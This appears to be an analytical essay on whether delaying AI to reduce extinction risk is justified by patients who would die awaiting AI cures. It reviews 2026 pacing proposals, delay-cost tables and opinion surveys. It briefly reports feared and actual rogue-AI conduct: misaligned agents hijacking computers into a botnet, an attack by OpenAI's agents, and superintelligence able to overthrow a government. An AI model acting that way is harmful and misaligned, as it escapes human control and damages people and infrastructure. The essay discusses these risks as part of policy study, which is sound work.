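Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry, lost his mother to cancer in 2018. In the center's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer*, he explains why the promise of a cure is so effective. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, and if AI can cure it, anyone who wants to slow AI down "is essentially letting people die". Accelerationists call the people who would die the invisible graveyard, a phrase critics of slow drug approval used earlier. Harris questions whether superintelligence could cure cancer at all, rather than replying that the cures would merely come later.

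Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, took a similar approach in June 2026, in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. She found herself hoping that the next AI models would disappoint, even though she carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Her mother, who has the same mutation, developed breast cancer at 45. Pierson was 35, and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks before. Fifteen years earlier Amodei, then a researcher in early cancer screening, had advised her on how to enter the field. In 2024 he predicted that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and perhaps cut cancer deaths by 95%.

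Her main reason is that she doesn't expect a cure soon. AI does best in areas like chess, mathematics and coding, where it can generate unlimited data and see at once whether it has succeeded. Cancer researchers have limited data, can't experiment freely on patients, and run trials that take as long as the disease does. She adds that medicine has yet to take full advantage of existing AI. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and won its makers a Nobel Prize, has not yet revolutionized drug development. According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she concludes that a cure is unlikely to come soon enough to outweigh the wider risks of rushing.

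Pierson, like the island patient, might die before a delayed cure arrives, so her willingness to wait is more persuasive than a healthy philosopher's. But it is limited evidence, because she thinks the cure she is giving up is improbable. A patient with eighteen months to live who believed the cure was two years away might well choose differently, and Pierson cannot consent for that patient.

Doubts about how many deaths AI would prevent weaken the warning, even if only people alive today count. Suppose that AI would prevent 95% of cancer deaths as soon as it arrived, and no other deaths. A year's delay would then lead to about 9.5 million preventable deaths instead of 62 million, and a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction would make up for almost nine years of delay instead of 16 months.

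Other writers gave the medical promise less weight, for different reasons. Huffington's TIME article *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype* (2026) called predictions of AI curing all diseases overblown and oversimplified. *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (Teslo, 2026) argued that people fear losing their agency and sense of purpose, and that a cure wouldn't restore either. A writer at The Argument was not fully convinced that AI threatened extinction but thought the possible damage to jobs, education and "the very core of what it means to be human" made AI riskier than any other technology.

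People who share that last worry may want a delay even if the chance of extinction is tiny. But the deferral reply would be weaker for them, because mishandling the labour market doesn't permanently forfeit medical advances, so they have to compare one set of temporary losses with another.

### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,386 people who work at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement that gave pacing its name. The signers included chief scientists at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, and Amodei and other founders of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

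The statement opens with the hope of "a dramatically better future". It then says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it, and that society may therefore "need the option to buy time". It doesn't mention future generations or the number of lives at stake, and the signatories could agree on it whether they cared about the next decade or the distant future.

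Of those who added their own comments, Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, came closest to the deferral reply. He listed curing diseases among the enormous benefits of AI and wrote that people could have these benefits while managing the risks, but only if they built the tools for pacing AI before they needed them. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that the effort had to be international and that implementing it badly could make things worse.

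Dean Ball, who signed, wrote in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduced that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". The number of people who would die because of such a slowdown depends on how fast AI would have advanced without it. If the unrestrained pace would be ten times today's, slowing to five times today's would still delay cures, even though patients would get them sooner than at the present pace.

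One reader compared asking people to wait for AI's benefits to telling children in December, with the presents already under the tree, to wait until February. The joke is about impatience more than death, but it points to a practical difficulty for the deferral reply. The nearer the benefits seem, the harder it is to persuade people to put them off, even briefly.

Some supporters avoided the problem by asking only for preparations. *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, a guest post on Noahpinion, recommended "low-regret" policies that would have little downside if the risks turned out to be overblown. Building a way to slow AI causes no deaths unless somebody uses it. *We Should Slow Down*, an August 2026 blog post, argues for slowing AI on the grounds that rapid change will strain social institutions that are already fragile. Its author worries that companies under pressure from competitors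 and debts won't give people a chance to adapt. This argument appeals to the interests of people alive today and doesn't depend on any particular chance of extinction.

### Amodei's slower pace

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei both warned of the harm from delaying AI and argued for delay. He told readers about his father, who died a few years too early for a cure, and about his own early-stage cancer, which doctors couldn't have treated fifty years before. He wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. He then asked companies to improve their models more slowly, and assured readers that "progress will still seem fast".

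All of this is about people now alive, and the dangers Amodei described were also near-term. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan began with outside evaluators working inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common limits, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

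If he is right that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, a delay of one or two years would make that 6 to 12. Some families would lose a parent during the delay, and his own family has lost one. His answer to them has to be that the delay makes their children much more likely to have the cures, and he believes it would greatly reduce the risk.

The replies came within hours. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let in outside evaluators as well. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Musk's whole response was "Dario is right". President Trump rejected the idea, saying it would hand China an advantage. He called its premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president.

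Trump's main objection, as Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) also describes it, was about America's lead, not patients. Chinese critics had the reverse suspicion, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China was calling the proposal a "Cold War tactic". Both are objections to premise 3. If only one side slows, the delay may not make anyone safer, and telling either government that the cures will still be there later doesn't address its concern.

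Others distrusted the people making the argument. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026) added in his newsletter, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the share sale. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answered that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, while evaluators invited in by a company have no such power behind them.

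That criticism does not refute the deferral reply, but it affects who can use it credibly. When a company's leader says patients should wait a little longer for a safer product, people may reasonably ask whether the company would also accept a delay that helped its competitors.

#### The accelerationist case for going slower

Pacing drew both opposition and unexpected support in the press. Kumar (2026) opposed it in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, published in TIME at the end of September. Six days earlier, in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) had argued for it to people who want AI to move fast, using the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The slogan adapts a military saying that soldiers who move smoothly get there sooner than those who rush and stumble.

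If the slogan is true, careful development does not delay the benefits of AI, and people worried about the invisible graveyard should favour it. If rushing has a one-in-five chance of causing an accident so bad that governments ban advanced AI for ten years, it delays cures by two years on average, as much as the longer of Amodei's two figures. Patients would then get cures sooner on average if slowing development by less than two years removed that risk.

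Pierson's essay gives a small real example. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 with a temporary block on most basic biology questions, for fear that somebody would use it to make a weapon. The block made it less useful for cancer research than weaker models. A couple of days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down. Better preparation might have avoided some of that. But this is only one episode, and the argument needs evidence that rushing makes long stoppages substantially more likely. The nuclear moratorium after Fukushima shows that an accident can lead to a long stoppage.

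### From two days to many years

In November Amodei made his proposal more specific, suggesting a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day period and delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks.

Lifland and his colleagues estimated how long each measure would delay dangerous capabilities or the automation of nearly all white-collar work. The table uses their median estimates as a rough guide to how much later the cures would come, and adds some of the longer delays proposed. The other figures are new calculations, which overstate the losses because they assume that AI would have ended all death as soon as it arrived.

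| Proposal | Delay to the cures | People now alive who would die in that time | Cut in extinction risk that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week wait before pretraining | 2–3 days | 340,000–510,000 | About 0.005 points |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, if it lasts | About 4 weeks | 4.8 million | 0.06 points |
| A legal waiting period of 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months | 18–26 million | 0.2–0.3 points |
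| The 2023 pause letter | 6 months | 31 million | 0.4 points |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 1–2 years | 62–124 million | 0.8–1.5 points |
| Shapira's wait until 2100 | 66 years | About 6 billion | None is enough, if the risk starts at 50% |

The case for the shorter measures depends very little on longtermism. A legal waiting period that cut the risk by half a percentage point would benefit people now alive even on these unfavourable assumptions. *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, a LessWrong post, says the choice between speed and safety "depends enormously" on how much one cares about people who don't exist yet. That is true of a wait until 2100, but whether to delay for a few months depends much more on whether the delay would make AI safer, and people who count only the living will often reach the same answer as longtermists.

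Lifland wants a slowdown of many years and thinks the short measures would achieve too little. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he wants, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

How hard it is to justify a long delay to people now alive depends on the starting risk. About 8% of them would die in ten years. If a launch today were safe, those people would lose a great deal by waiting. If it had a 75% chance of killing everybody, as in the AI Futures Project's illustration of full speed (treating a takeover as extinction), most of them would have died anyway. A ten-year delay would then need to lower the risk by only about two percentage points to make up for those deaths. Lifland and Amodei disagree about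 how dangerous AI is and how quickly people can make it safe, so they can recommend such different delays even if they agree about whose lives matter.

Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, made the case for delay in a November podcast interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He estimated a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal them, and the companies could no longer risk slowing down even if their own models were going wrong.

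Bostrom took a milder position on Joe Rogan's podcast. According to the summary in Shortform's *#2525*, he said that a brief, deliberate slowdown just before superintelligence could vastly improve safety, but doubted that companies would agree to one voluntarily. His paper on timing recommends the same late, short pause.

### Changed wording and changed minds

Advocates of slowing AI now talk about its benefits more readily than they used to, and some people find this tiresome. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential and asserts, without arguing for it, that things will go well if everybody does their job. But such an opening is poor evidence that anybody has changed their mind. Amodei was already writing about cures at length in 2024, and in 2026 he still wrote about them but also asked for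 a slowdown.

The heads of leading companies have joined the argument, and they want shorter delays than most of the people who were making it before them. The movement as a whole, however, has not shifted from astronomical stakes to short delays. The 2023 letter asked for six months and left out the far future. Shapira's figure of 66 years followed in 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares called for an indefinite ban in 2025, and Lifland was asking for many years in December 2026. Alexander and Nanda were already advising people to emphasize present lives in 2022.

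Longtermist arguments also face the objection about AI successors, which the newer arguments avoid. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* makes that objection but grants that the replacement of humanity by AI would be "an absolute disaster" for the eight billion people now alive. An advocate who argues from the interests of those people therefore starts with that point conceded, though an accelerationist can still reply that they also stand to lose from delay.

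A few people did change their minds. Amodei, who saw little point in a pause in 2023, says two things have since convinced him to slow down: the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, and the attack by OpenAI's agents. Both are reasons to believe that the danger is near, but they don't bear on whether one person's later cure can make up for another person's death.

Altman's stated position changed more. He had used hardware overhang as a reason for speed, and now he agreed that companies must pace frontier development. OpenAI's agents had caused the incident, and he said the company had been discussing the subject for weeks. Musk's agreement wasn't a change of position, since he had signed the pause letter in 2023.

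Government policy also shifted slightly. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came out after Trump had dismissed pacing, and Amodei wrote in his November essay that it recommended steps similar to his own embedded evaluators. He also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both measures can make a later slowdown easier to verify. But a government can support both without accepting any delay to AI, and Trump had cited competition with China as his reason for refusing one.

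A company's actions are better evidence than its leaders' writing, provided the company gives something up. Anthropic's six-week wait is a real commitment, but Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. There would be stronger evidence that the deferral reply had persuaded somebody if an opponent like Andreessen accepted a delay because the cures would still arrive, or if a group of patients who expected a cure soon agreed to wait. Pierson comes closest to that, but she already had doubts about the cure.

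## What surveys and experiments show about public judgement

The deferral reply depends on people seeing a permanent loss as much worse than a delay. Psychologists have tested part of this by asking the public how bad human extinction would be. Pollsters have often asked whether AI should develop more slowly, but they have rarely asked what people would give up to slow it.

### Extinction and near-extinction

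Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction that most people would see a bigger step from peace to near-extinction than from near-extinction to extinction. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. The researchers used 80% rather than 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the step from nobody dying to 80% dying was worse than the step from 80% to 100%. The researchers counted those who thought the second step was worse as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

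Most participants answered as Parfit had expected. The researchers also gave other participants altered versions of the question, in a British sample of 1,251 and an American sample of 855.

| Version of the question | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% |
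| It makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity has a very long and excellent future if it survives | 77% | 67% |

All the changes made a statistically significant difference except sterility in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people think mainly about the immediate victims and overlook the long term. People who did better on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

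The version with the excellent future is closest to the deferral reply. In it, humanity recovers from the catastrophe that kills 80% and then enjoys the same wonderful future, so the catastrophe only postpones that future, while extinction forfeits it. Most participants thought losing that future was worse than the deaths of 80% of humanity and the delay combined. This is awkward for accelerationists, because making the future sound better will also make extinction seem worse to many people.

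But the wording probably contributed to this result, because only the description of extinction included a statement that all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever. Participants also compared outcomes that were certain, so nobody had to weigh a few percentage points of extinction risk against a parent's cancer treatment.

Schubert and colleagues tested the plain wording on people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. People who give the deferral reply may therefore take for granted a judgement that most of their audience won't make unless somebody mentions the future.

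#### How much priority extinction should have

People can think extinction is terrible and still worry more about other things. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, ran five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction, but saw it as one of several important issues. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, and people thought the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority.

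Somebody who accepted the astronomical-waste argument would have a threshold far below 30%, so participants evidently don't reason that way. However, 30% is not the risk at which they would slow AI down, since a person can support a two-year delay while caring more about schools or hospitals.

Coleman and colleagues also found that arguments did little to change how people ranked extinction against other issues. In the earlier experiments, a few sentences about an excellent future had more than tripled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. The two results may be compatible, since people can come to see extinction as a far greater loss and still rank it low because they think it is unlikely. If so, advocates of slowing AI would gain more by convincing people that the risk is high than by describing the future they could lose.

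### Whether happy people who don't exist yet count

The astronomical-waste calculation also assumes that creating happy people is good, which Narveson denied. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of one million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy. Participants rated how one more birth would change this world, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. The average rating was 5.06 if the new person was extremely happy and 3.08 if extremely unhappy. Participants thought the happy person improved the world about as much as the unhappy one worsened it, so their answers showed no sign of the procreation asymmetry.

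A second experiment, with 369 people, gave similar results. Adding a happy person scored 5.64 when the world was otherwise empty and 4.74 when it already held ten billion people. Caviola and colleagues also describe a study by the economist Dean Spears about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of his participants thought the child's future happiness and suffering were both relevant to the decision. Only 15% counted the suffering alone.

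On average, then, people neither share Narveson's neutrality nor add up lives as Bostrom did in 2003. In another experiment, about 400 people chose between two happy civilizations, one always ten times the size of the other. Both would last for millions of years without running short of resources. A score above 4 meant a preference for the larger.

| Choice | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 people | 5.12 |
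| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 |

Participants cared less about size as the numbers grew, and slightly preferred a civilization of one billion people to one of ten billion, although on the total view the larger civilization is ten times better in every comparison. Their median ideal size for a happy civilization was 1.5 million people. Someone who thinks like this is unlikely to be more convinced of the deferral reply by the fact that a supercluster could hold 10³⁸ people.

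People may care more about how long humanity lasts. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a small but long-lasting humanity, for example one million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter-lived one. The researchers interpret this as a wish for humanity to continue, beyond concern for anybody's welfare. Such a wish would support the deferral reply without counting future lives, because humanity continues during a delay but not after extinction.

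Two evaluators criticized the experiments on happy people in reviews that David Reinstein summarized for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. One, Stijn Bruers, was only weakly confident that people reject neutrality, because their answers may depend on the other options available. The other, who was anonymous, objected that an average of conflicting moral views may not be anybody's view. An average of 5.06 could mean that nearly everyone saw a small improvement, or that some saw a large one and others saw none. This evaluator also doubted that people with no experience of choosing between populations were giving considered answers. In one experiment, fewer than half of the participants noticed that two populations had the same total happiness.

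### Slower AI at a price

Most polls about the speed of AI don't mention any downside to slowing it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. In that survey, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Three months earlier, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that views on AI's pace leaned negative even among younger adults. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, reports that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it, and are optimistic about its scientific advances. So at least some people who expect benefits from AI still want it to slow down.

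Two polls from 2025 did include a tradeoff. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Eighty percent said yes, 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and the rest were unsure. Nearly as many, 79%, thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many respondents must want both. Gallup didn't ask what they would do if the rules put the lead at risk, which is Trump's objection to pacing.

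The other poll came closer to the deferral reply. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% preferred companies to take their time over AI and avoid errors, "even if that delays breakthroughs", while the other 23% wanted companies to move quickly and accept some mistakes. The sample was 2,123 adults, according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). But the question understates the stakes on both sides, because a "breakthrough" might be a cancer drug or just a better phone, and few people would describe human extinction as a mistake.

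None of these polls mentions that some patients would die waiting for cures. Other polls may do so, but the omission here is the main gap in the evidence, because the warning against slowing AI is about those deaths.

The results by age suggest that respondents weren't thinking much about cures for themselves. Axios reports that 91% of baby boomers wanted companies to go slowly, compared with 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z. Older people are the most likely to die during a delay, so they should have been the least willing to wait if they expected AI to save their lives and answered in their own interest. Perhaps they were thinking of their grandchildren, like the 80-year-old in the earlier example. They may also have doubted that any cure would reach them in time, or disliked AI more than younger people do.

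Support for a pause is also high, at least when respondents aren't told how long it would last. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe, and only 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible. The institute organized the 2023 pause letter, so it has an interest in such results. If Barnett is right that proving safety might take developers decades, many of the 64% could have agreed to a far longer wait than they imagined.

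### Bostrom's and Barnett's conjectures

Bostrom defended his focus on people now alive partly by saying that voters and governments usually give little weight to people not yet conceived who might live in future millennia. He pointed out that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for their present citizens. A critic replied that rules on nuclear waste cover hundreds of years into the future, and that most politicians would be horrified if everybody became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily.

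About four-fifths of participants who were asked the plain question about extinction thought the step from nobody dying to 80% dying was worse, which fits Bostrom's remark. But a short reminder about the long term roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, so at least some participants had overlooked the future rather than dismissed it. No experiment described here measured how much weight people give to distant millennia, and "little" may well be accurate. But Bostrom's timing models give future people no weight at all, which poorly describes people who think adding a happy person improves the world and who want humanity to last.

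Barnett conjectured that support for caution depends heavily on how the choice is described. He agreed that most people would want to go slowly if they were told only that a new technology might cause extinction or save many lives. He expected significantly more support for a fairly fast pace if people were told that the technology would probably save them and their families, and that the risk of extinction was only 1–2%. For the same reason, he gives little weight to polls in which most people favour a pause.

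Polls that mention AI's benefits, or another reason for speed, partly support him:

- Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) asked 1,000 adults to weigh better lives and richer economies against safety risks and disrupted livelihoods. Forty-seven percent leaned towards slowing AI and 24% towards speeding it up, with 29% in the middle.
- *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites a 2023 poll in which 72% wanted to slow AI and 8% wanted to speed it up. In a more detailed version of the question, support for slowing stayed at 72%, but support for speed rose to 15%.
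- America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, but 50% still preferred limits.

More information can increase support for faster AI development, though the faster option didn't win any of these polls. The death of a relative is a much more personal loss than slower growth or a Chinese lead in AI, and could change more minds.

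Barnett's proposed wording would make the results hard to interpret, because it mentions both lives saved and a very low risk. If only people now alive count and AI would end all death, a risk that low justifies less than three years of delay. People who chose speed after reading his wording might accept the deferral reply in principle but think the risk was too low to justify a long delay. A fair test would mention deaths from delayed cures to a randomly chosen half of the sample. Within each half, some people would hear that the risk was 2% and others 20%, and everyone would hear how long the delay would last and how far it would lower the risk.

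None of these results tests Häggström's guess that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for a far longer life. The 30% figure from Coleman and colleagues comes from participants who were ranking social problems, not accepting a gamble with their own lives.

### Jobs, distrust and data centres

People may want slower AI for reasons unrelated to the deferral reply. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern is that self-driving trucks will take his job. That would be a reason for him to want a slowdown even if AI could never kill anybody. In the AP-NORC poll, roughly eight in ten people wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers, and about as many wanted it to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Seven in ten Americans expect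 AI to cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Others object to AI companies or data centres. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had cooled after two years of improvement, especially among young adults, who had become more sceptical about how businesses use it. In a YouGov (2026) poll, 60% opposed building data centres in their own communities. In the Gallup survey on safety rules, 30% of those who wanted to keep the rules trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who preferred speed. The question about keeping the rules covered data security as well as safety, so a person worried about stolen medical records would have had reason to be among the 80% who wanted to keep them.

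Fear of AI is also part of the explanation. CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This worry is weaker than the premise that a catastrophe would forfeit the benefits permanently, since an AI could harm many people without ending medical research. Not everyone who expects the worst wants to prevent it, either. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which beliefs about the end of the world helped predict whether people wanted to prevent global dangers or ignore them.

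People's reasons for supporting a delay affect what they would accept later. A truck driver who wants to keep his job won't be satisfied by proof that AI is safe, whereas somebody who accepts the deferral reply should then want the cures quickly. Quinnipiac also found Americans divided about AI's effect on health care. Those who expect no medical benefit see no loss in a delay, but might change their minds if AI cured a disease that someone in their family had.

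Häggström wants the informed consent of the world's people, with a solid majority in favour, before anyone builds superintelligence. Support for the faster option in these surveys was between 5% and 33%, well short of such a majority. But the polls covered only Americans, who were not told about patients dying during a delay.
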